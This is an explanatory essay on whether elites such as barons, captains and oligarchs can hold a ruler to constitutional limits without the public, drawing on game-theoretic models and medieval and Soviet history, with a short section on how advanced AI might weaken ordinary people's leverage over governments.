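# Can Elites Hold a Ruler to a Constitution Without the Public?

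## What does it mean for elites, rather than the public, to enforce a constitution?

A constitution is a set of rules about who may govern and what the government may not do. Some countries, such as the United States, write these rules in one document, while others, such as Britain, rely largely on custom. The rules limit a ruler only if somebody can punish the ruler for breaking them. In a democracy, people usually expect the public to do this by voting, striking, withholding taxes or, as a last resort, revolting. Through much of European history, a much smaller group enforced the rules: barons, senators and city nobles, who had soldiers, money or offices that the ruler did not fully control. They sometimes held kings or magistrates to their promises for centuries, but they often failed, sided with the ruler for personal gain, or fought each other instead.

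The record of elites enforcing constitutions is newly useful because some researchers expect advanced AI to take away much of ordinary people's power over governments, while a few firms and states gain a great deal of power.

### The ruler's promise problem

Most merchants repay their loans without a lawsuit because they know that a court can order payment and send bailiffs to seize their goods. A lender can't rely on this threat against a king, because the judges and bailiffs work for him. *An economic analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) starts from this problem. Governments enforce other people's contracts, but no government will enforce a contract against itself when it would rather break it, which is the only time enforcement matters. Thomas Hobbes made the same point in 1651, writing that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound," because a sovereign can repeal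 any law that troubles him.

Levinson (2011) argues in *Parchment and Politics*, an article on why powerful people ever obey constitutions, that relying on a supreme court to enforce a constitution leaves open why anyone obeys the court. Judges command no troops, so a president with majority support needs some other reason to listen to them. The same problem arises for elections, federalism and every other institution that lawyers offer as the enforcer. None of these institutions can hold a ruler to the constitution unless somebody with power prefers to keep it in place.

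Traders often manage without courts because a cheat loses future business. Leeson and Suarez explain that this seldom works on rulers because subjects cannot credibly threaten to stop dealing with a ruler unless they can leave, and most cannot afford to emigrate. Their remaining option is rebellion. A ruler is usually stronger than any one group of subjects but may be weaker than all of them together, so a group will rebel only if it expects enough others to join. Economists call this a coordination problem. Each group waits to see what the others will do, and some may read the ruler's promise differently, never have heard of it, or not care about a promise that benefits somebody else. A ruler who needs money quickly will break his word if he sees them all waiting.

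Rulers have their own reasons to want limits on their power, since nobody lends cheaply to a king who can cancel his debts. The Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power* describes the best-known example, the English Crown after it accepted tighter limits in the late seventeenth century. Lenders became confident of repayment, the cost of government debt fell even as the amount soared, and the Crown could do more than before, including win wars against France. The article grants that the promise to lenders was not the only cause of the boom. Even if a ruler can benefit from limits, he still needs someone to enforce them.

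### Rulers, elites and checks

The *ruler* is the person or small body that commands the central government, such as King John of England in 1215. Today, the ruler may be a president or a party leader. An *elite* is a person or organisation that the ruler does not fully control and that has enough force, wealth or office to hurt the ruler. A baron with a castle, a bank and an army command can each be an elite.

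An *elite check* is a limit on a ruler that holds because other elites would punish him for breaking it. For example, a king may leave his barons' lands alone because he expects the barons to take up arms together if he seizes them. Writing the limit down is neither necessary nor enough to create it. In *Accessing the State*, a study of modern dictatorships, Meng argues that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state and so strengthen his potential challengers. On that view, a council with no control over budgets, troops or ministries does not restrain him.

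*Popular leverage* is the power ordinary people have because rulers need their work, taxes, military service or obedience. A wartime government that depends on munitions workers has to listen when they threaten to strike.

A *self-enforcing constitution* is a set of limits that everyone with the power to break them, including the ruler, finds it better to keep, without an outside enforcer. Leeson and Suarez stress that a limit can be too harsh to last, because a king left with little but his title may prefer to gamble on a war, however real the threat against him. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that democracy in the United States had become self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery, a large exception. Such success is uncommon. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that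 democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years.

Levinson gives several selfish reasons why powerful people might prefer constitutional limits. A settled way of resolving disputes is easier than fighting over each one, even for those who would have chosen different rules. A faction in power today may want the same protection when it is out of power. And people who have built careers and alliances around existing rules lose the benefit of that work if the rules are abandoned. But he notes that these motives fail when the stakes are high enough, and powerful people then interpret even clear constitutional text to suit themselves or find a way around it.

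### Three things that can make a limit hold

The first is mass resistance. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, which collapsed within days because workers went on general strike and civil servants refused to carry out the plotters' orders. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this kind of enforcement as a coordination problem among citizens, who must agree on which government acts they will resist.

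Elite resistance needs fewer people than public resistance. The English barons who rebelled in 1215 renounced their loyalty to King John, took control of London with help from townsmen, and made him accept a charter. Leeson and Suarez describe the episode as "citizen rebellion", but the groups that mattered in their account were barons, clergy, knights and towns, and most of the population belonged to none of them.

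The third mechanism is habit and belief about what is legitimate. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, even though barons no longer keep armies that could punish a refusal. Josh Chafetz, a law professor who wrote a reply to Levinson, thinks people obey constitutions partly because they feel a moral duty to accept what the community has decided. Levinson doubts that duty alone is enough. Abraham Lincoln put saving the Union above constitutional rules on presidential power, and many people still think he was right. The disagreement is hard to settle because officials who obey from duty behave the same way as those who obey from fear until the fear goes away. The other two mechanisms also involve beliefs, since rebels need some shared idea of what counts as a breach.

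Elite resistance is the subject here. Mass resistance and belief come in where they support it or take its place.

### A ruler and his captains

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson models elite enforcement in which the public plays no part. In his model, an island yields its ruler a steady income, *R*, from taxes and rents. Challengers arrive at random, on average *λ* times a year, and the ruler needs captains to help him defeat each one in battle. Fighting is costly to the captains, so they fight only if they expect a wage afterwards.

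Once a battle is over, the ruler would like to keep his captains' wages for himself. Suppose first that each captain deals with the ruler alone and doesn't learn how the ruler treats the others. If the ruler cheats one captain, only that captain can respond by withdrawing support, so the ruler can stop paying captains one at a time. Because captains foresee this, the ruler can raise only a limited force. Myerson proves that the ruler would always be better off with a larger force than he can credibly promise to pay.

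Now put the captains in a court, where all of them learn if the ruler cheats any one of them, and suppose that a single grievance destroys their trust. None of them expects to be paid any more, so none has a reason to fight, and the desertion takes no heroism. A ruler who cheats then enjoys the whole of *R*, but only until the next challenger arrives and finds him undefended. If he discounts the future at a rate *δ*, that is worth *R*/(*δ* + *λ*) to him. Paying *n* captains a wage *y* each, and winning each battle with probability *p*, is worth (*R* − *ny*)/(*δ* + *λ* − *λp*). He keeps his promises if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which a little algebra turns into

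*ny* ≤ *R* × *λp*/(*δ* + *λ*).

The left side is the wage bill, and the right side is the share of his revenue that the ruler can credibly promise to other people, which depends on how often he expects to need them. As an invented example, suppose the discount rate is 5% a year and the odds in each battle are even. If a challenger comes every five years on average, the ruler can credibly promise 40% of his revenue. If one comes every hundred years, he can promise about 8%. A ruler who expects no challengers can't credibly promise anything, because the captains have nothing to withhold.

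This is a constitution only in a limited sense, since Myerson says the contract is between the leader and his active supporters and doesn't include the general population. The model also assumes that all of a wronged captain's colleagues will desert, although a real ruler can try to buy them off one at a time. But it shows that elites could restrain a ruler for reasons that have nothing to do with public opinion. In the model, that restraint depends on his need for them.

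### Why AI raises the question

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens as well as they do partly because they depend on them. States have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. This dependence may matter more than elections. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. If AI systems did most of the work, tax revenue would come mainly from AI profits. Automated police and armies would replace the people who might refuse orders. Elections could continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring voters.

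The nearest thing to evidence is the rentier state, which lives on oil or other rents and depends less on taxing its people. *The Intelligence Curse* takes its title from the comparison with such states. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, overstates the comparison when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs and services for their citizens, though those citizens have little say over who governs them. Norway, which had a parliament and a working tax system before it found oil, stayed democratic. So the comparison supports a narrower claim, that a government with its own income can ignore its people and some do. It also understates how independent a ruler with AI could be, since oil states still need human soldiers and police. *Preparing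 for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a dictator without that need, whose AI systems follow his commands and perform the key functions of the state.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right and the public is left with very little leverage, several elites could still remain: companies that own the most capable AI systems, states that control the computing power, perhaps an army command. Each might be able to hurt the ruler, and each would have reason to fear a ruler nobody could restrain. The hope is that they would hold him to limits for their own sake, as barons once did, and that this would also give everyone else some protection. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes something close to this, a scheme in which the people, the state, enterprises and AI systems can each check the others. Some of these checks look fragile, though. The people's checks on enterprises include strikes,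 which would have little effect on a firm that no longer needs workers. The state's checks on enterprises are regulation, antitrust law and taxation, which do not depend on labour as directly.

Myerson's captains had power over the ruler because he could not win without them. A ruler whose own AI systems could defeat every challenger would not need captains. It is unclear whether several elites would still control something he needed and could not simply take, and whether they would use it against him or share the proceeds with him.

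No state has yet governed a public that had no leverage over it, so the evidence has to come from places where elites did most of the enforcing. This evidence is indirect because those elites relied on human soldiers and workers for their own power.

| Where | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| England | 1215–1225 | Barons made King John accept Magna Carta. War resumed within about three months, but revised versions, the last in 1225, endured. |
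| European assemblies | 12th–18th centuries | Nobles, clergy and towns bargained with kings over taxes. England's Parliament grew stronger; France's Estates General did not meet between 1615 and 1789. |
| Venice | 12th century–1797 | Nobles chose each doge, the city's head of state, and kept him under close limits until Napoleon ended the republic. |
| Florence | 1434–1532 | The Medici family came to dominate the republic's offices and eventually ruled as dukes. |
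| Poland-Lithuania | 1569–1795 | Nobles elected their kings. From 1652 a single deputy could break up the parliament, and by 1795 neighbouring powers had divided the whole country. |
| Roman Republic | 509–27 BC (traditional dates) | Leading families shared high office for centuries, until generals turned their armies on the city and Augustus emerged as sole ruler. |
| Modern dictatorships | since 1945 | Results vary. Soviet party leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964; China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit under Xi Jinping in 2018. |

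## Why would elites resist a ruler together instead of each making a separate deal?

A king who quarrels with all his barons at once is in trouble, but he rarely has to quarrel with them all. He can seize one baron's land and give part of it to a neighbour, who then has a reason to hope that the victim loses. Weingast builds his model of resistance around this kind of deal. A ruler faces two groups of subjects and needs the support of at least one to stay in power. He can rob one group and share the takings with the other. A group loses something by resisting him, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join in. Weingast's groups are citizens, but the same reasoning applies to two barons.

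### Robbing one baron and paying the other

In an example with invented numbers, a king tosses a coin each year to choose which of two barons to rob. He takes 4 from the loser, pays the other baron 2 to stay quiet, and keeps 2. Resisting costs a baron 1. If both resist, the king backs down and the seizures end for good. If only one resists, he still loses the 1 and the seizures continue. The table shows each baron's gain or loss in a single year, with the robbed baron's number first.

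| | Bribed baron stays quiet | Bribed baron resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Robbed baron submits** | −4, 2 | −4, −1 |
| **Robbed baron resists** | −5, 2 | −1, −1 |

The robbed baron would resist if the other baron joined him, but resisting alone only adds to his losses. The bribed baron is better off by 3 if he stays quiet, whatever the robbed baron does. If both barons cared only about this year, the king would always get away with the robbery.

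They may also care about later years. While the scheme lasts, each baron has an even chance every year of losing 4 or gaining 2, which is an average loss of 1. Suppose that a baron who takes the bribe can never again count on his neighbour's help, so that the seizures go on forever. He then saves 3 today and loses 1 a year, on average, from next year onwards. How much that future loss weighs depends on his discount factor, *d*, which is what he thinks 1 next year is worth today. The whole stream of losses is worth *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, which adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*). He resists only if

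*d*/(1 − *d*) > 3, which means *d* > 0.75.

A less patient baron takes the money.

Patience alone doesn't ensure that the barons resist together. With a *d* of 0.9, each baron values the future losses at 9, three times what resisting would cost the bribed baron today. But if each expects the other to stay quiet, resisting still costs 1 and achieves nothing, so both stay quiet every year. Economists call this an equilibrium, because neither baron can do better by changing only his own behaviour. Both barons resisting is also an equilibrium, and a king who expects it has no reason to attempt a seizure. The barons would be richer in this second equilibrium, but they can stay stuck in the first for generations.

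The example also depends on the robbed baron bearing a grudge. If the baron would forgive his neighbour after a year, the neighbour would prefer to take the 2 now and resist next year, however patient he was. The neighbour would face the same temptation next year, so he might never resist.

The king can weaken the check by raising the bribe. If he pays 3 instead of 2, the bribed baron gives up 4 by resisting, and the baron's average yearly loss under the scheme falls to 0.5. The baron then resists only if *d* is above about 0.89. If the king offers only 1, the threshold drops to about 0.57. But a bigger bribe reduces the king's profit. To buy off a baron with a *d* of 0.9, the king would have to give him more than three quarters of what he seized.

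A king can pay smaller bribes when the baron he bribes is less likely than others to be the next victim. If that baron thinks he has at most a one-in-three chance of being next, the bribes cover his expected losses and he will not resist, however patient he is. A king who always robs the same sort of person is therefore much safer than one who robs at random. In the thirteenth century, English kings taxed Jewish communities almost at will, and no baron went to war over it.

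### What a public rule adds

Real barons also have to agree on what counts as a seizure. A king who takes an estate usually has a pretext, such as an unpaid debt or a charge of treason, and the neighbour who receives half of it has an interest in accepting that pretext. Weingast's solution is a public rule that specifies in advance which acts both groups will resist. The rule changes what each baron expects the other to do, without adding soldiers or changing the numbers in the table. If both have sworn to treat any seizure without a trial as a cause for war, and each knows that the other has sworn it, each can expect the other to fight when such a seizure occurs. A promise to "rule justly" would help them coordinate much less, because two barons can disagree for years about whether the king has broken it.

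A rule can only select an equilibrium that already exists. If the barons are too impatient (*d* below 0.75), staying quiet is the only equilibrium, and a better-drafted rule won't help them. Even patient barons may fail to agree on a rule, because they want different things from it. Weingast stresses this asymmetry, which makes it hard for groups to agree on a common rule without a deliberate bargain.

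Weingast's *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005) looks for such bargains in political crises, and one of its main examples is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s, Charles II rewrote the charters of towns that had elected his opponents, the Whigs, and the rival Tories approved. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well, dismissing them from local office when they would not help him repeal the laws against Catholics. In 1688 leading men from both parties invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to intervene. The Declaration of Rights that followed in 1689 listed specific things a king may not do, including raising taxes or keeping a peacetime army without Parliament's consent.

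The order of events fits the two-baron game well, since the Tories acted only after the coin had come up against them. But the episode illustrates the game more than it tests it, because William brought a large Dutch army and the game does not include a foreign invader who does the fighting.

### Why a ruler might want a court that can remove him

So far the barons have had to force a rule on the king, but Myerson explains why an ambitious leader might offer them one: he needs captains who trust his promises. However, the court described earlier, whose members all desert a ruler who cheats one of them, can hurt him only when the next challenger appears. Myerson calls this a weak court and shows that it is often too weak to be useful.

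In his worked example, a ruler has revenue of 90 a year, the discount rate is 5%, and a challenger arrives every five years on average. Each captain bears a cost of 5 whenever he fights, and every rival leader has 30 captains. To match them, the ruler must promise 30 captains 2.5 a year each, or 75 in all. Once he is safely in power, keeping this promise is worth 100 to him, counting all future years. Cheating everyone and keeping the full revenue until the next challenger arrives is worth 360. The captains can foresee that he would gain by cheating them, so none of them joins him.

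Now suppose the captains can depose him as soon as they stop trusting him. Myerson calls this a strong court. The leader then gains nothing by cheating, so the captains can believe his promise and he can recruit his 30 captains. He keeps only a sixth of the revenue, but a leader who refuses such a court ends up with no army and no revenue. With these numbers, a leader who deals with each captain separately can't recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 12 captains, and a weak court raises that limit only to about 16.

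The leader needs the court in order to recruit his captains, but once he wins he would be better off without it. One way to escape it is to hire new men. Myerson notes that the courtiers must have some control over whom the ruler recruits, because a ruler who can always replace his old supporters has no reason to pay them.

Even a strong court restrains a ruler only if all the captains turn on him when he cheats one of them. In Weingast's account, by contrast, a bribed baron lets the ruler rob his neighbour in return for a share. Myerson accepts that the captains' reaction depends on what they have come to expect of each other, and that they may not react at all if they regard the victim as an outsider. So a court still needs something like Weingast's public rule, or at least an understanding about whose mistreatment should make them all turn on the ruler.

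Myerson has more trouble explaining Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, who both killed members of their own courts and stayed in power. He argues that a tyrant can spread so much suspicion that his supporters cannot act together, and that the people who first helped him to power must have misjudged him. This is a reasonable account of how Stalin rose, but it explains less well how he lasted. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, the sort of challenge that should bring down a ruler whose captains have good reason to distrust him, but Stalin stayed in power for another twelve years.

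### What a castle was for

Barons who can act together must still be able to hurt the king. Myerson's captains hurt their ruler by staying at home. A medieval baron could also take things with him, and *Feudal political economy* (Desierto and Koyama, 2024) bases its model on what he could take.

In Desierto and Koyama's model, a would-be king offers each lord a share of a common pool in return for contributing his land and soldiers. A lord who refuses may have to fight. Nobody can enforce the bargain afterwards, so the king may later cut a lord's share, and the lord may rebel and take back whatever he can hold. Desierto and Koyama call an asset *non-appropriable* if a rebel can keep it out of the king's hands. The standard example is a castle, which also protected the farmland around it. A small garrison that could hold out through a siege of a few months was usually enough to make an attack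 expensive.

Another invented example shows how this protects a baron. A realm produces 100 a year, and the king's share is 40%. He is thinking of taking the shares of several barons, which add up to 15%. If they can leave with castles and land worth only 10, he will have 55% of the remaining 90, or 49.5. That is more than the 40 he has now, so he cheats them. If they can leave with 30, he will have 55% of 70, or 38.5. That is less than 40, so he keeps his word, and the barons don't have to fight.

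The barons can see this too, which makes them more willing to join the king in the first place. Desierto and Koyama therefore conclude that the easier it is for a feudal king to seize his lords' resources, the less likely his realm is to hold together, because he would rather put up with occasional rebellions than share what he has.

Castles probably also made it easier for barons to coordinate. A baron with strong walls could rebel before knowing who else would join, because he could hold out while the others decided. Barons were also more likely to join the 1215 revolt against King John if their rebel relatives held more castles.

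### Did private castles hold kingdoms together?

Many scholars see private castles as a nuisance that kings had to get rid of. The political scientists Christoffer Cappelen and Jacob Hariri, who took this view in 2022, collected data on who owned castles across Europe and used the crown's share to measure how far the state had monopolised force. In their account, private castles threatened rulers who were trying to centralise power, so rulers banned, captured or demolished them.

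*Castles* (Desierto and Koyama 2026) uses the same data to argue that this is wrong for the Middle Ages. Between 1088 and 1500, the crown's share of castles in England, France and Castile shows no lasting rise. It was about 24% in England and 8% in France, and the highest figure for any of the three was 39%, in Castile. Strong kings don't seem to have been seeking a monopoly. Philip Augustus of France, who conquered Normandy in 1204, gave castles to lords he wanted on his side. The lords had to hand them back whenever he asked, a common feudal arrangement that kept "private" castles partly under royal control and let a king use them in wartime.

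This is good evidence that medieval kings tolerated private castles, but weaker evidence that the castles held their kingdoms together. Kings may have tolerated them only because they couldn't afford to garrison them all. Desierto and Koyama count 225 baronial castles and 49 royal ones in England in 1154, and they credit baronial castles with helping the Normans control the country. But 1154 is a poor year to use, because England was just coming out of a long civil war in which lords had built castles without permission. The new king, Henry II, pulled many of these down.

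France is also an awkward case for the theory. French lords held a larger share of their country's castles than English lords did, yet for much of this period the French king had little real authority far from Paris, and Desierto and Koyama's own earlier paper calls England the more consolidated realm. They can fairly reply that their theory concerns what castles were worth, which a simple count doesn't measure, but then the count is also weak evidence for the theory.

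Both sides agree that castles eventually became obstacles to rulers, so they disagree less than they appear to. Desierto and Koyama date the change to the early modern period, when rulers stopped depending on what their nobles contributed. Until then, a king who cheated a baron lost soldiers he needed. Once kings could hire their own soldiers, they had less reason to tolerate a baron's castle.

### What happened when cannon arrived

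Cannon provide a rough test of the theory because they made castles less valuable for reasons largely unrelated to any one king's bargain with his barons. If castles had been making kings keep their promises, kings should have broken more promises and faced more rebellions in the fifteenth century.

Desierto and Koyama first check that castles had become less important by listing every military engagement they could find in two English civil wars. In the First Barons' War of 1215–1217, 3 of the 60 engagements were pitched battles, and nearly all the others were sieges or other fights over castles. In the Wars of the Roses (1455–1487), when rival branches of the royal family fought for the throne, 20 of the 54 engagements were pitched battles. In 1464 Bamburgh became the first English castle to fall to cannon, and in 1485 Henry Tudor invaded and won the crown without a siege.

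As predicted, England went through one rising or civil war after another from 1450 to 1497, and kings who won crushing victories had to fight again a few years later. But there were other good reasons for this. Henry VI had long spells of mental illness, England had just lost almost all its land in France, and two families had plausible claims to the throne. Castles were also still useful. They or fortified towns featured in 34 of the 54 engagements, and the garrison at Harlech in Wales held out until 1468. The English evidence is consistent with the theory, but I don't expect it to persuade someone who blames the weak king and the disputed succession.

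France is more informative, because guns had a different effect there. The French crown controlled most of them, whereas in England many great nobles had guns. When a league of princes rebelled in 1465, Louis XI had an artillery train that needed 1,200 horses, and he took the castle of Gannat in a day. The crown's bill for gunpowder rose from 20,000 livres in 1442 to 500,000 in 1544.

Engineers did learn to resist cannon with low, thick, earth-backed walls and projecting bastions, but private lords couldn't afford them. A plan to protect Rome with eighteen bastions fell through in 1542 after the first one cost 44,000 ducats. The new fortresses belonged to governments, which put most of them on their frontiers. In the seventeenth century, Louis XIII had castles in the French interior demolished.

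The effect of losing the castle as a defense depended on who held the new weapon. In England several nobles had it, so all of them could attack and none could safely defend, and thirty years of intermittent war followed. In France the king held most of it, and the nobles lost much of their power to resist him. They remained rich and troublesome for a long time, but they could no longer retreat to their castles and wait for him to offer better terms.

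### How long rulers lasted

If barons with their own soldiers made kings keep their bargains, kings should have been safer on their thrones where such barons existed. Blaydes and Chaney (2013) checked this by comparing how long monarchs reigned in Western Europe and in the Islamic world. Reigns in the two regions were similarly long in the eighth century, but over the following centuries Christian kings reigned increasingly longer than Muslim sultans.

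Blaydes and Chaney attribute the gap to how rulers raised their armies. A European king got his soldiers largely through landowners, so he had to bargain with them. Landowners who benefited from the bargain had less reason to overthrow him. Many Muslim rulers relied instead on mamluks, soldiers they bought abroad as slaves, so they needed little from local landowners.

This is the broadest evidence that restraint can make a ruler more secure, but it is indirect. A long reign doesn't show that a king kept to any limits. Europe's monarchies were also moving towards inheritance by the eldest son in these centuries, and killing a king who has a recognised adult heir is less tempting because it doesn't leave the throne empty. The timing is also disputed. The explanation relies on feudal lordship replacing an older public order, but since the early 1990s historians led by Dominique Barthélemy have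 questioned whether there was such a sharp break. *The ‘Feudal Revolution’ After All?* follows that debate through four later books. *Missing Discussions* (2023) argues that Islamic political writers probably had no tradition of advocating institutions to restrain rulers, and a theory about how sultans recruited soldiers does not explain why nobody proposed such institutions even on paper.

The mamluks show that elites can have the power to punish a ruler without having a constitution. In 1250 mamluk officers in Egypt murdered their sultan, and the throne soon passed to one of their own. Ten years later Sultan Qutuz, another former slave soldier, led them to victory over the Mongols, and a group of his fellow officers killed him on the way home.

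## What stops the elites who check a ruler from eliminating one another?

After Qutuz's murder, the throne went to Baybars, one of the officers who had killed him. Officers strong enough to remove a sultan can also remove each other. In the two-baron game, a king had to pay one baron to abandon the other, but elites can also rob each other without a king's help. If they do it often enough, nobody will be left to check the ruler.

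Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied this problem assuming that no promise is binding, in the 2006 working paper *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, which became the 2008 article *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. They found that some groups survive even so, because members who could carry out a purge fear being victims of the next one.

### Three members who are safe

Each member of the group has a fixed amount of power, such as soldiers or committee votes. Any subgroup with more than half of the total power can permanently expel everyone else without loss to itself. The survivors divide the government's income in proportion to their power. They can then purge again, and everyone knows this in advance.

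Suppose three members, A, B and C, have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so a purge needs more than 6, which any two members have together but none has alone. If C proposed expelling A, B would refuse. B's share of the income would rise from a third to four ninths, but C would then hold more than half of the remaining power and could expel B as well. A would turn down an offer from either colleague for the same reason, and all three survive.

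A single person is stable, and a larger group is stable unless it contains a smaller stable group with more than half of the power. A pair is therefore unstable unless its members have exactly equal power, while a trio is stable as long as no member has more power than the other two combined. Acemoglu and colleagues infer that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. Argentina's 1976 junta had three members, but they were the heads of the army, navy and air force, which explains the number at least as well.

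### Adding a fourth member, and a fifth

Now a fourth member joins with a power of 10, which makes him the strongest. The original three hold 12 of the total 22, a majority, so together they can expel him. Because they are a stable trio, they can do this without fear of being expelled by one another afterwards. He can't save himself by offering two of them an alliance, because he has more power than any two of them combined and could later expel them.

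Adding a fifth member with a power of 20 makes the member with 10 safe again. The total is now 42, so a purge needs more than 21, and the new member falls just short on his own. The other four have 22 together, enough to expel him, but the member with 10 won't help because he knows he would be the next victim. Without him, the other three have only 12. The new member can't find partners for a purge of his own either, because he outweighs any three of the others combined and could expel his partners next.

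If the ruler is the member with 20, the elite check may fail. His four colleagues have enough combined force to remove him, and they may all want him gone, but he is safe because one of them is more afraid of the other three than of him.

*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, uses these numbers to describe Stalin's succession. Stalin is the 20, his former secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria is the 10, and Nikita Khrushchev, Georgy Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin are the other three. Stalin died in March 1953. As the arithmetic predicts, his colleagues then turned on Beria, arresting him in June and having him shot in December.

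Anyone who knows the outcome can easily pick numbers that fit it, and the years on either side fit less well. Stalin had Nikolai Voznesensky, a member of the ruling Politburo, shot in 1950, when the group was supposedly stable. The trio that survived Beria should also have been stable, but Khrushchev forced Malenkov out as prime minister in 1955 and replaced Bulganin in 1958.

### How a fairer split can make a group less safe

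In this model, bringing more people into a ruling group or making its members more equal can set off a purge, even though both seem like natural ways to protect the group. The earlier example of the 10 showed that adding someone can be dangerous, although in that case the newcomer was the victim.

Levelling can endanger other members of the group. Suppose a reform weakens the ruler, the strongest of the five, from 20 to 11, which reduces the total to 33. Members 3, 10 and 11 now have 24 between them, and they form a stable trio because the ruler no longer outweighs the other two combined. They can expel 4 and 5, who were both safe when the ruler had 20.

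A stricter voting rule can backfire in the same way. Suppose the original trio of 3, 4 and 5 decides that a purge needs more than two thirds of the power. Members 4 and 5 have 9 out of 12, which is enough. Once 3 has gone, 5 has only five ninths of what remains, too little to expel 4. So 4 can safely accept the offer he used to refuse, and the rule meant to protect the weakest member leads to his expulsion. Under simple majority rule, 3 is safe only because 4 and 5 can't trust each other, so a binding promise from 5 not to expel 4 would also lead to 3's expulsion.

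When members have nearly equal power, the stable group sizes are 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, each one less than a power of two. In a group of four or five, any three members have more than half the power, so they can expel the rest and remain as a stable group of three. In a group of six, the strongest three have slightly more than half and can do the same. In a group of seven, a purge would take at least four members, but groups of four, five and six are all unstable, so nobody can safely join the purge. The same reasoning explains 15 and 31.

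These exact numbers don't deserve much weight. If members have exactly equal power, as on a committee with one vote each, neither member of a pair can expel the other, and Egorov and Sonin show that the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A committee of three is then unsafe, since any two can expel the third and be safe from each other afterwards. For large groups, the predictions become absurd. A senate of 1,023 nearly equal members would be stable, but if one of them died, the strongest 511 would expel the other 511. No real senator could work that out or count on 510 colleagues to have done so.

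More generally, whether a group is safe depends on which members could do without the others, and whether those members would be safe from one another once the others were gone. You can't tell from the number of members or how evenly they share power.

The evidence from real governments is only loosely related to this question. Egorov and Sonin cite Francois, Rainer and Trebbi's finding that African ruling coalitions are fairly large and represent ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. This fits a model in which the winners sometimes keep members they don't need. But a president who feared a rebellion in any region he left out would also appoint a broad cabinet.

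### What the model leaves out

Purges in the model destroy no wealth, but real ones can start wars. When 3, 4 and 5 expel the 10, each of their shares grows by five sixths. If the fighting destroyed more than about 45% of the realm's wealth, all three would end up poorer than if they had left him alone. A baron with a good castle might be able to do that much damage.

A victim can also take his strength with him, as rebel lords do in Desierto and Koyama's model, and this changes who is in danger. A ruler who finds even his weakest lord worth keeping will want to keep all the stronger ones as well. In the purge model, by contrast, the member with strength 10 is purged because he is strong. The results differ because Egorov and Sonin assume that a victim's strength passes to the survivors, so a group never weakens itself by purging.

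That assumption also removes any reason to worry about foreign enemies. If the soldiers of the member with strength 10 went home after his fall, the group's strength would drop from 22 to 12. If they faced an invader with a strength of 15, the other three members would have a good reason to tolerate the strongest one.

Power also changes over time. Suppose the member of the original trio with a power of 5 expects to have 8 by next year. He will then have more power than the other two combined and can expel them both. They could expel him first, but the member with 4 would then expel the member with 3, who therefore gains nothing by helping. A group that is stable today may be unable to stop a member whose power is growing faster than the others', which could also be true of companies racing to build AI. A death can be just as destabilizing because it turns a safe trio into an unsafe pair,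 as happened in Rome when Crassus died and left Caesar and Pompey.

Reputation gives rivals another reason to spare each other. Egorov and Sonin describe a second model, in which a ruler and a challenger fight and the winner decides whether to execute the loser. An execution makes the winner safe for a while, because a dead rival can't return. But it also gives him a reputation for killing, so whoever overthrows him later will be more afraid to let him live. Rivals may settle into sparing each other and taking turns in power, or into executing whoever loses. Once the executions start, they are hard to stop, because a ruler who has already executed one rival has less to lose from executing another.

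Soviet leaders stopped killing rivals who lost power struggles. Beria was the last to be executed, and Malenkov ended up managing a power station in Kazakhstan. This may be one reason the ruling trio didn't last, since members of a ruling group will take more risks in a power struggle if the loser is demoted rather than killed.

### Who holds the weapons

Elites can also make purges harder by changing who is armed. Winters (2011), in the chapter *Ruling Oligarchies* of his book *Oligarchy*, regards attacks by other oligarchs as one of the greatest dangers that the very rich have ever faced. By oligarchs he means people with enough wealth to pay for its defence, so the word is narrower than "elite" is here and excludes, for example, a general without a fortune. *Billionaires Oligarchy within*, a review of the book in La Vie des idées, explains that he sorts oligarchies by whether oligarchs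 can use violence themselves and whether they live under shared institutions or more personal rule. This gives four types, shown here with some of the cases that Winters discusses under each.

| Type | Who is armed | Who protects an oligarch from the others | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warring | Each oligarch | He protects himself | Medieval European lords, Appalachian feuds |
| Ruling | Oligarchs, partly disarmed | The oligarchs together | Athens, Rome, Venice, Siena |
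| Sultanistic | One oligarch, who can overpower the rest | That one oligarch | Indonesia, the Philippines |
| Civil | The state, and no oligarch | Impersonal law | United States, Singapore |

The purge model describes the first two types best. Lords with private armies can remove a king, but they can also use those armies against their neighbours. Winters argues that oligarchs who want to rule together must therefore give up at least some of their own force. Noble families have less to fear from each other if they keep their retainers out of the city or leave the fighting to soldiers they hire jointly. But this also makes them less able to threaten a ruler, and whoever commands the hired soldiers could use them against the families.

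In what Winters calls a sultanistic oligarchy, the oligarchs have given up nearly all their power to one of their own, who protects them from each other and from the poor without the law-bound institutions of an impersonal state. A protector strong enough to stop their feuds is also strong enough to rob them. Guriev and Sonin, as summarised by Egorov and Sonin, argue that oligarchs who could choose their protector would therefore more often pick a weak leader and live with some feuding.

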